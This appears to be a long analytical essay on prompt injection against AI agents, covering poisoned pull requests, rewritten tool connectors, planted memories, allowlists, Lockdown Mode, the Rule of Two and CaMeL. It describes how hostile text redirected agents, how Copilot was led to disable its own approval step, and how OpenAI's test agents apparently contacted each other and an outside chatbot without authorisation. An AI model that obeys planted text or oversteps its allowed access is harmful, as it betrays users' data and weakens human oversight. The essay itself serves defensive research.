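Some months earlier, attackers could exploit a flaw in the same Claude extension without a second extension. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the user only had to load a hostile web page. The security company Koi showed that an attacker could then read the user's email and send email in the user's name. The extension accepted messages from a trusted web address, which software from another company, Arkose, had left open to abuse. Anthropic fixed its part in January 2026 and Arkose fixed its part in February.

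### Coding agents that read what strangers submit

Many software projects now have an agent that examines each pull request (a proposed change to the code) before any person does. If the project is public, anyone can submit a pull request and write its description.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that automates security testing, tried to redirect agents with outside text on projects belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how the attack works. Someone submits a pull request with what looks like a tidy bug report. The agent takes commands from the description, the software around it approves them as harmless, and the agent runs them and posts the output in the public discussion. In Anthropic's case the output included secrets. The project's maintainers could read the whole exchange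 afterwards, but by then anyone else could have read it too.

Meged argued that the injection only delivered the attack, and that the damage came from approving a command that looked safe and publishing its result by default, two decisions that each made sense alone. If he is right, a model more resistant to injection would have stopped this particular text, but other text could still have exploited the same two decisions.

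Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported and paid a reward for it, and each time he found another. He said that every fix showed him where the new boundary was, and that by the last round his method needed no outgoing connection and left nothing in the logs. This is the same pattern as Pope's game of ping-pong, but in the software around the model instead of in its training. Meged thought that paying for flaws one at a time let a company treat a design problem as a series of small ones, though he did not consider the fixes careless.

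Google's agent, Gemini CLI, failed in another way, by not enforcing the operator's restriction when the command ran. The resulting advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's Codex, when several stages of a job shared a workspace, a later stage treated what an earlier one had written there as trusted. A stranger's text could then reach the later stage without being identified as the stranger's, just as a hotel's claim loses its source when an agent saves it among the user's preferences.

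An approval step doesn't help if the agent can turn it off. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* collects flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger published almost daily in August 2025. In one, planted text made GitHub Copilot edit its own settings so that it could run commands without asking. In another, Claude Code could leak data through a few commands that it was allowed to run without asking because they seemed harmless.

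### Tools that change after the user has approved them

The owner of a tool server can rewrite its description at any time, and until 2026 there was little evidence about how often owners do. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, another of the four July reports, tracked 2,517 connectors, which link Claude or ChatGPT to other companies' services, such as Slack or Dropbox. Over about six weeks, 931 of them (37 percent) changed in some way.

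| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| Connectors that could only read and gained the ability to make changes | 21 |

None of these changes was an attack, and most were probably routine improvements. The headline figure of nine minutes also depends heavily on a few busy companies, since Datadog's connector alone accounted for 310 changes. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. Still, the counts show how quickly an approval goes out of date. An administrator who approved Dropbox's connector at the start of the study approved 8 tools. Six weeks later the connector had 24, some of which could delete or overwrite files.

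The 283 connectors are the most relevant to control over inputs. ChatGPT had added a field in which a connector can write instructions to the model. One company used it to tell agents to send a report whenever a tool gave a bad result. PromptArmor notes that such a report could include sensitive data the user was working with. By agreeing to connect a service, the user had also let its owner put instructions in the model's context alongside those of the principals.

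An attacker who controls the connection can replace what the agent would have seen, as well as add to it. In Preamble's *ToolJack*, the attacker's program took the place of the real browser extension and answered Claude's queries about the browser. The victim had four tabs open, but Claude reported two, both of which the attacker had made up.

The attacker now had the same complete control over Claude's view of the browser that Pope had said principals have. The case also exposes a weakness in recording inputs. A perfect log of Claude's context would have shown two tabs that never existed, so the owner would have had to compare the log with the browser's history to discover the deception.

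### Memories planted by email or a web page

In Forcepoint's demonstration, a travel assistant looks for advice and finds a page made to resemble an emergency booking notice. The page includes text that people can't see. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, a separate program removes the page's code and gives the model all the remaining words, including the hidden ones. The assistant saves the false information as a useful fact, and when the user later asks about travel, it recommends a fake company. Khodayari and colleagues had measured this weakness in models that received only a page's plain text.

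Forcepoint suggested that such a memory could resurface months later. Its example illustrates a method but doesn't establish a flaw in any named product. However, the security company Radware found a set of flaws in ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, if a user had connected Gmail, a hidden instruction in an incoming email could take effect when they asked ChatGPT to read the message. BeyondMachines reports that attackers could also make the instruction persist, and advises teams that don't need ChatGPT's memory to turn it off.

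Of the July reports, the memory study, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the most careful measurements. The researchers sent agents a single email and counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a later session. They used real agent software and a working mail server, but with invented users in closed test environments. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on Anthropic's agent software with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

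Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to write these emails by having it practise on their own imitation agent. The model received no feedback from its targets, and each target was sent only one email. The experiment therefore supports the earlier concern that attackers, too, can rehearse in secret. However, the researchers assumed that the email had reached the inbox, and spam filters would stop some real attempts.

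When the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the full attack succeeded in only 1 of 56 cases on OpenClaw and 13 of 56 with Sonnet 4.6. On OpenClaw the agent still saved the false memory in 38 cases, but it almost always mentioned doing so, which means a user who reads the reply could delete the memory. This simple precaution does less for agents that check mail on a timer, because there may be nobody reading their replies.

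*Bad Memory* (2026) suggests that these rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. It found that the success of such attacks and how long the planted text survives vary substantially between systems and models. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with a deliberate delay. The planted memory does nothing until the user brings up a sensitive subject, so an owner who tested the agent on everyday tasks would find nothing wrong.

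### Attacks in use and confirmed victims

Some text on the web was clearly written to redirect other people's agents for gain. For example, 31 businesses used buttons to try to get into assistants' memories, and a fake Python library contained instructions for agents to pay a fee. Both attacks are in use, but neither has any known victims.

None of the demonstrations above has a confirmed victim. Microsoft says that EchoLeak harmed no customers, and the ShadowLeak report gave no evidence that the attack harmed any. Hexnode (2026) noted that as of July 16 nobody had publicly reported an attacker using the flaw that Manifold found in Claude for Chrome. Novee's case comes closest because the secrets belonged to a real Anthropic project, but a researcher obtained them and reported it.

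Some attacks may have caused harm that was never made public. Researchers usually publish a flaw after the maker has had time to fix it, so their reports tend to describe attacks that were stopped before criminals used them. Victims have fewer reasons to publish. A company that loses data through its agent may prefer to handle the matter privately, or may never notice the loss, since EchoLeak and several of the other attacks included instructions for the agent to hide what it had done.

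Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims notice 1 in 10 successful attacks and make public 1 in 10 of those they notice. Each attack then has a 1 percent chance of becoming known, and if the chances are independent, the probability that none of N attacks becomes known is

0.99ᴺ.

If each attack had a 1 percent chance of producing a publicly known victim, the chance of seeing none would be 37 percent after 100 attacks and 5 percent after 300. A lack of public victims would be unsurprising after 100 attacks, but it would be very strong evidence that 10,000 had not happened. This conclusion depends on the assumed 1 percent, which nobody has measured.

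The number of demonstrations is also a poor guide to danger. Aim Security, Zenity, Manifold, Novee, Radware, Forcepoint and PromptArmor all sell security products or services, and finding a flaw in a famous product is good publicity for them. A month may have many disclosures only because one researcher published a lot, as Rehberger did in August 2025. Popular agents also attract more scrutiny, so an obscure agent may have no reported flaws only because nobody has examined it.

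A demonstration shows that a route existed in a specific version of a product, with specific permissions, on a specific date. One success refutes a claim that outside text can't reach the user's passwords or make the agent send mail. In the exposure calculation, it shows that p was above zero for at least one message. It doesn't show how large p was, how many hostile messages agents receive, or whether the route is still open.

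### Inside the laboratories

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, without authorisation, agents in its own test and training environments had exchanged messages with one another and one had queried an outside chatbot. A developer should have the most control over inputs in such environments, where it writes the tasks, supplies the tools and decides what the agent can reach.

In these incidents, the agents' own actions brought in material that no tester had chosen, whereas a stranger's text set off the other cases. Belrose's argument relied on developers choosing what an AI sees during training and testing. On this evidence, that control depends on how well the developer has restricted what the AI can do.

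## Designs that restore control over inputs, and what they cost

An agent's owner can regain some control over its inputs by restricting where it can look, for example with an allowlist of sites it may visit. The software around the model enforces the list, so text on a page can't make the agent visit a site that isn't on it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a programmer who turns on internet access in the coding agent Codex can list the permitted domains and limit the kinds of request the agent sends.

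An allowlist would have kept most agents away from the fake Python library that Zscaler found, because few people approve a site they have never heard of. But it also blocks every useful page that isn't on the list. In the hotel task, a user who approved only two booking sites would never learn that a hotel charged less on its own site.

### Why an approved site still carries strangers' text

A domain name identifies whoever runs the site, but many sites mostly publish other people's writing. A hotel's page on a booking site may combine the site's own text, the hotel's description, guest reviews and an advert that an advertising network picks as the page loads. A user who approves the site approves all of these writers, including people who haven't written anything yet. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker's influence over trusted sites as low-bandwidth but live. The attacker may have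 only a comment field to write in, but can use it at any time after the user approves the site.

An advert can misdirect an agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. Their agent, which worked from screenshots, looked for a cookie notice to close, clicked the advert and went to a site the attacker controlled. A strict allowlist would have blocked the visit to an unlisted site but would not have removed the banner from the approved page.

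The owner could approve writers instead of sites, and let the agent read only documents by the firm's own staff. Such an agent could answer questions about the firm's price list, but it couldn't read a supplier's invoice.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. This optional setting limits or turns off live web access, deep research, Agent Mode, images in answers, file downloads and live connections to other services. An organisation's administrators can choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

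With the setting on, ChatGPT reads web pages only from copies that OpenAI has stored, and no request leaves OpenAI's network. Strangers wrote those pages, and the copies can preserve whatever they planted, so the setting mainly restricts where information can go rather than what ChatGPT reads. Without live requests, the ShadowLeak email could not have made deep research send private data to the attacker's server. Turning off images closes a route like the one EchoLeak used in Microsoft's Copilot.

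Lockdown Mode therefore limits one kind of influence. OpenAI claims only that the setting reduces the ways an attack could carry information out of a conversation. A planted sentence could still make an answer wrong. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that ordinary software disables a feature, so no wording can persuade the model to use it. Where OpenAI could not give such a strong guarantee, it turned some features off entirely.

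The mode removes most of the abilities that made ChatGPT an agent. For example, ChatGPT could not look up tonight's room rates or book a hotel. OpenAI says the mode is for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it.

### Giving up one of three abilities

Lockdown Mode removes one of the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an agent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak its owner's secrets to anyone who gets a message in front of it. If any one is missing, the attacker either can't reach the agent, finds nothing worth taking, or can't get the data out.

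Leaks are easier to prevent by restricting where an agent can send data than by inspecting what it sends. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a program that searched outgoing text for a secret. A simple cipher got the secret past the program a third of the time, whereas a list of permitted destinations was not bypassed.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the same idea into a design rule. Let a be 1 if the agent processes untrustworthy inputs in a session, b be 1 if it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and c be 1 if it can change things or communicate externally. The rule is

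a + b + c ≤ 2.

Ability c is broader than Willison's third item because it includes actions such as deleting a file or buying a product, even if no data leaves. If a task needs all three abilities, the agent should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

Meta's example is an assistant that has all three abilities because it summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. The hotel task also involves all three, and its user could give up any one of them.

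| Ability given up | How the hotel task would change | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside content | The agent reads only colleagues' mail and the firm's own list of hotels | Replies to clients and current prices |
| Reaching private data | The agent gets a city and a date, and browses without signing in | All help with email |
| Changing things or sending | The agent drafts replies and recommends a hotel | The time it takes to send and book |

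The last choice costs least here, but it turns the agent back into an adviser.

A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's text, labels every pair of abilities "Safe". That label is stronger than the rule's stated aim of avoiding the most damaging consequences. An agent that reads web pages and edits a public wiki, but has no access to private data, could still fill the wiki with scam adverts. An agent that reads outside content and private files but can't act could still give its user a false answer.

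Memory creates another gap, because the rule applies within a session. On Monday, an agent that can't send anything might read private mail and web pages and save a note. On Tuesday, it might send mail without opening any web pages. Each session seems to have only two abilities, but the note can carry text that an attacker planted in Monday's reading into Tuesday's context. For the rule to hold, the designer has to treat any note the agent writes after reading outside content as outside content too.

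### CaMeL: a plan made before anything is read

The Rule of Two treats the agent as a single unit with one set of permissions. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed CaMeL, which separates the model that reads outside content from the model that chooses the actions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how it grew out of the Dual LLM pattern, which he had proposed two years earlier.

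Willison's pattern uses two models, here called the planner and the reader. The planner sees the user's request and can call tools. The reader handles outside content and has no tools. It stores each result under a label, and the planner can refer to the label without seeing the result.

The DeepMind researchers found that planted text can still change the data an agent uses, even when the planner chooses the right steps. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But if somebody has planted text in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there.

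CaMeL adds a piece of ordinary software, an interpreter, which runs the plan and keeps track of the data.

1. The planner receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables whose contents the planner never sees.
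3. When the plan needs a fact from a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If an email is about to go to an address that came from a stranger's message, it can refuse or ask the user.

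The tags spread as the program computes new values from old ones. If S(x) is the set of sources behind a value x, then for a value that the program works out from x and y,

S(f(x, y)) = S(x) ∪ S(y),

where ∪ combines the two sets. An address that the reader extracts from a newsletter is thus still tagged as the newsletter's.

In an ordinary agent, the model picks each action after reading everything so far, aₖ = π(cₖ₋₁). In CaMeL, it writes a program P once and the program picks the actions:

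P = π(s, u) and aₖ = P(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

The results x₁ to xₖ₋₁ can fill in values and determine which branch of the program runs, but they can't add a branch that the planner didn't write. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

### The hotel task under CaMeL

For the request "answer my unread email and book the cheapest suitable hotel", the planner might write the following plan before any message is opened.

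| Line of the plan | What outsiders supply | What the interpreter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the unread messages | The messages | Nothing, as the policy allows reading |
| Have the reader draft a reply to each one | Whatever the reply responds to | That the reader returns only text |
| Send each reply to the message's sender | The address and part of the text | Whether that person may see everything the draft drew on |
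| Have the reader find where and when the user needs a room | The city and the date | That the answer is a city and a date |
| Search, and have the reader extract prices and locations | The prices and locations | That each price is a number |
| Book the cheapest suitable room | The hotel's name and price | Whether the policy allows a booking based on outside content |

Suppose the newsletter contains an instruction to forward the client's messages to the newsletter's sender. The reader may be fooled, but it has no mail tool, and no line of the plan forwards anything. If the reader drafted replies from the whole mailbox, it might be tricked into copying the client's proposal into the reply to the newsletter. The tags would show that the draft depended on the client's email, and a policy could block sending it to anyone but the client.

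A hotel can still mislead the agent with a false price. Suppose it advertises a room for £40 and charges £90. The reader extracts 40, which is a number, as the plan requires, and the program picks the hotel because its price looks lowest. The attack works without giving the agent an order or adding an action. Checking sources doesn't help, because every price comes from the hotel that charges it, and a policy that demanded a trusted source would block all bookings. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering, because false data sends the program down a branch that the planner wrote for honest data. Their fake cookie notice worked the same way on an agent protected by CaMeL.

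Tracking where data comes from helps when one source is authoritative. In the refund case that Amazon's researchers tested, the platform's order record determined the amount. An interpreter could require the amount to come from that record and reject a figure from the buyer's message.

Other parts of the task would fail even without an attacker. The booking site requires a code that it has emailed, and the agent can fetch the code only if the plan already includes that step. A planner with knowledge of booking sites might include the step but can't plan for every request in the emails. If the client wants last year's figures, the agent must find a file to reply usefully, and the plan doesn't provide for that.

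*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" fixes the action but takes the amount and the payee from the file. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" and "answer my unread email" leave the action itself open. On an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, prepared attacks succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases for this last kind of request, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two kinds. Requests that leave the action open save the user the most explaining, but they are the easiest to hijack and the hardest to plan ahead for.

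This loss of generality is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes 11 researchers who recommend a family of such designs because the designs "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

### How much usefulness the plan costs

CaMeL's designers wrote that it effectively solved AgentDojo. Later tests agree about its security and disagree about its price.

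The least favorable result for CaMeL comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing system. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose each step as it works, completed 59. So did Progent, an earlier system that restricts which tools an agent may call and how. A few attacks succeeded against each of these two systems. SecureClaw's designers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run it in their setup, which may have caused some of CaMeL's failures.

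Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). They divided each AgentDojo task among several agents, ran CaMeL on every agent and made 949 attacks on each model. They switched off CaMeL's policies on data, so the results reflect only the effect of the fixed plan.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
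| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

They also measured usefulness on a second benchmark, a set of 112 maintenance tasks for industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Plans from better models include more of what a task will need, so this loss should keep shrinking as models improve. One of CaMeL's designers worked on both this study and Foerster and colleagues' study, so it would be good for other researchers to confirm the trend.

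In the GPT-5.5 row, by contrast, no attack worked even without CaMeL, so a business that added CaMeL would have lost some usefulness and gained nothing that this test could measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger, adaptive attacks might still work. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model is that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on which attacks somebody thought to test.

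Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had fixed its plan before seeing any results. In some less obvious failures, an agent asked for data on one machine and period returned data for a nearby machine or period, and the program continued with it. In the hotel task, the equivalent would be a search that finds nothing for 12 March and returns rooms for the 13th, so the program books the wrong night. The planner also has to know the exact format of each tool's reply in advance, so somebody has to document it for every tool.

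### Cheaper designs, and harder settings

Several later systems give up part of CaMeL's guarantee so that agents can complete more tasks. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models, using software that rewrote the attacks whenever they failed. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Progent, which can update its restrictions as the agent works, reduced completion by at most 7 percentage points. So did Ma's own system, ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it traces back to the user.

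The rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7 percent of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every prepared attack on the same model, let through 28 percent of the rewritten ones. Limits on actions don't depend on how an attack is worded, but part of their protection comes from also blocking work the user wants. When a request didn't specify an action, Progent and a similar system often allowed the agent only to read, so it couldn't follow the attacker's instructions or do much for the user.

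Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A policy can check a call to a tool named "send email", but it has little to check in a click, which may log in or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer. The planner also has to prepare for far more situations. In Foerster and colleagues' system, the average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

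The headline result is that the protected agent kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. This means that of 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected version completed 62 at least once in five attempts. It completed 31, or 28 percent, on the first attempt. A user would need some way to tell which attempts had worked, and failed attempts on a real computer may leave changes that need to be undone. The models also processed 88 percent more text with the protection in place.

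For agents that type commands, *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear benefit from either Progent or a simple rule-checker based on CaMeL's central idea. In nine of ten comparisons with undefended agents, the difference in attack success was within the margin of error. Progent also cut usefulness by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models for which *INFUSE* measured it. The rule-checker was not the full CaMeL, which would have replaced the agent's loop, so its results are evidence about how hard it is to add CaMeL's idea to an existing agent, not about CaMeL itself.

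Many businesses just isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, which is an even weaker defense. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an isolated agent is still allowed to send email, planted text can make it send confidential data in a message that looks normal. Stopping this requires knowing where the message's contents came from.

### When one agent gives orders to another

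CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its guarantee breaks down when agents work in teams. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' main example, a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and tells a messaging agent to send it. But someone has planted a sentence in the database asking for the data to be sent to an outside address as well.

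The coordinator's plan doesn't change, because its planner never receives the data. But the coordinator includes the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planner treats every instruction as its user's request and so adds a line to email the outsider. All three agents were running CaMeL, and each behaved as designed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their larger test had this form.

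They also prove that the problem arises in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns outside content, if agents can put a tool's results into their next instruction. In any such system, some user request will let outside content into an agent's instructions, even if every agent is secure by itself.

The remedy sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent gets values derived from that output in variables that its planner can't read. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded on any of the five models. It lowered scores on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

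The remedy depends on the interpreter correctly tracking which values to trust, and this tracking has a known flaw. Suppose a program sends a message to the user's assistant, or to the user's accountant if a web page contains a certain word. The page's author then helps determine who gets the message, but the interpreter may still tag the recipient as trusted because both names came from the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues inherited this flaw with CaMeL's code and say that fixing it is important future work.

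### Asking a person

Meta's rule relies on human approval for tasks that need all three abilities, and CaMeL can ask the user when a policy is in doubt. Both therefore depend on how well people judge the requests. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, only 13.6 percent of paid testers refused an obviously dangerous command. If planted text redirected an agent in 1 percent of attempts, and a person caught the result that often, the rate would fall to

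0.01 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 0.0086.

Approval would prevent about one in seven of the attacks that got past the model, and probably fewer if the attacker made the action look routine.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges this problem, which it calls user fatigue. Willison adds that it can affect even the most careful people, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in March 2025 while jet-lagged. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies that decide when to ask the user. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

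An interpreter that tracks sources can make approval more useful. It can request approval only when outside content is about to affect something important, which would reduce the number of requests. It can also show the user where a value came from, so a request might read "send this file to an address found in a newsletter". An ordinary agent can't reliably identify the source, because everything it has read is in one context.

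Even a well-designed approval request can contain false information that nobody has checked. "Book the Station Hotel on 12 March for £40" looks correct to a user who doesn't know that the hotel will charge £90. Approval works best against obviously strange actions, such as a payment to an unknown account, and does little about false facts.

A user can also approve the whole plan before it runs. This protects the user more in CaMeL than in Claude Code, because nothing a CaMeL agent reads later can add a step. Approval is practical for a short plan, such as the six lines of the hotel task, but few users would read the 213 lines that a typical computer task requires.

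### What developers say about a full solution

Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog's commentary on Meta's announcement, welcomed this statement because developers had been suggesting only months earlier that they could fix the problem, and some at Anthropic and OpenAI still were. Meta's rule, though, applies only until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections.

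OpenAI has taken a similar position on its browser agent. In February 2026 it attached an "Elevated Risk" label to certain functions of the Atlas browser, ChatGPT and Codex, saying that some features that use the network carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". It will remove a label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. This commits OpenAI only to reducing the risk to a level it considers acceptable, not to eliminating it.

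CaMeL's designers wrote in their paper that prompt injection was not yet solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further in December 2025, warning that it may never be possible to fully prevent these attacks. Both statements are consistent with the falling attack rates in the developers' tests, because a rate can fall for years without reaching zero.

Developers' advice to businesses has moved towards limiting what an agent can do. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells security teams that a valid password may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. It advises them to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within set bounds.

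It is unclear how many businesses use these designs. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people have turned on Lockdown Mode. A user or an administrator has to choose the setting, and OpenAI tells most users that they don't need it. The evidence for CaMeL and its successors comes from benchmarks, not from products in daily use. These designs are also hard to sell because customers notice at once when an agent can't finish a task, but they can't tell what the protection was worth if an attack never came or the agent would have resisted it anyway.

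## How the loss compares with managing human employees

The optimists valued complete control over an AI's inputs because no employer has that control over what staff see. A bookkeeper has always read letters and emails from strangers. An agent that reads the same mailbox loses the advantage the optimists claimed, but it isn't necessarily worse than the bookkeeper. That depends on how easily strangers can deceive each of them and what the employer can do about it.

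### How often employees fall for deceptive email

Many organisations test their staff with simulated phishing emails, which are harmless copies of the emails that fraudsters use to steal passwords or install malicious software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such programme at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In 2023 the centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated email in each of eight months, and recorded a failure whenever somebody clicked the link. It set its mail filters to let these messages through, so the results show how employees responded without that protection.

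The subject of the email made an enormous difference. These are six of the ten emails.

| What the email was about | Recipients | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| An Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| A building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| A traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| The dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| The vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

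About 10 percent of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. Only 3.5 percent failed four or more times, and one person failed every time. But hundreds of employees who had resisted seven emails clicked on the eighth.

Across all ten emails, the average click rate was about 12.7 percent, and each employee received about 7.5 emails on average. If every email had an independent 12.7 percent chance of working, the share of employees who clicked at least once would be

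1 − (1 − 0.127)^7.5 ≈ 0.64.

The actual figure of 56 percent is not far below this, so the clicks did not come mainly from a small gullible group. As with agents, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds against most targets.

Training barely helped. The medical centre randomly divided its staff into five groups. Employees in four groups saw a lesson about phishing whenever they clicked, and the control group saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, while changing the email's subject could move the rate by 29 points. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between how recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked.

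One reason is that people ignored the lessons. They closed the page immediately in 37 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the type of lesson, and completed only 24 percent of lessons overall. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with, since they chose to finish it. Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished a lesson without interactive questions showed no such improvement, which counts against that explanation. They also describe an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit from this kind of training and some evidence of harm.

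### Why a click rate is not an attack success rate

It is tempting to set the 12.7 percent beside the rates for agents and conclude that agents are already harder to fool. But the probability that one deceptive email causes a loss is

P(loss) = P(read) × P(click | read) × P(loss | click).

The click rates are percentages of everyone who received the email, including people who never opened it, and they do not measure what would have happened after a click. A click alone can sometimes infect a computer, but in other attacks the victim still has to type in a password. Tests of agents, by contrast, usually ensure that the agent reads the planted text, and they count only completed actions.

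Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the recipients read an email and a quarter of those who click give away a password. A click rate of 12.7 percent then means that 3.2 percent of the emails sent, or 6.4 percent of those read, lead to a stolen password. Either figure could be compared with an agent's attack success rate. The attacks also differ, because the medical centre sent the same prepared text to thousands of people, while the entrants in Gray Swan's contest could keep revising theirs. A swindler who spent three weeks studying one bookkeeper would probably have a better than 12.7 percent chance of getting a click.

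A fair comparison gives people and agents the same material. The two studies of dark patterns did this and reached opposite conclusions, even though they had three models in common. The table shows how often the deceptive designs worked, first for all designs and then for those that appeal to what other customers do. The *DECEPTICON* figures are for websites built for the study.

| | All designs, *DECEPTICON* | All designs, *SusBench* | Appeals to other customers, *DECEPTICON* | Appeals to other customers, *SusBench* |
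|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% | 17.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% | 88.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% | 94.1% | 6.1% |

*DECEPTICON* blamed the underlying models more than the software around them. That is hard to reconcile with *SusBench*, where the same models did about as well as people. Differences between the tasks may explain more. One *DECEPTICON* task was to buy "the best Air Fryer", which left the agent to decide what was best, so a message promoting one fryer could look like evidence in its favour. The tasks in *SusBench* were more specific, and a message about what other customers had chosen might promote a free trial that nobody had asked for. If this explanation is right, agents are about as reliable as people when their instructions are precise and much worse when they have to use judgement.

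The *DECEPTICON* websites also put agents at a disadvantage, because software tried each task during construction and then made the deception harder to avoid. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same three models also fell for 67 to 70 percent of the designs on copies of real websites, compared with 33 percent for people. *SusBench* had only 29 human participants, mostly young and well educated, and a moderate difference could go undetected in a group that small.

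Both studies tested tricks designed for people, not instructions addressed to an AI, such as a hidden line telling the reader to forward the mailbox. Few bookkeepers would fall for such a line. Agents therefore seem to share many human weaknesses and to be vulnerable to prompt injection as well.

### What a log can and cannot establish

If a bookkeeper makes a bad payment, the employer can search the bookkeeper's email and perhaps browsing history, but not phone calls or conversations in the corridor. A log of an agent's whole context, by contrast, includes everything the model read.

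A complete log still doesn't show why the payment was made. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. A log may show that an agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the email's recipient came from the page, the user's instructions or the model's own reasoning.

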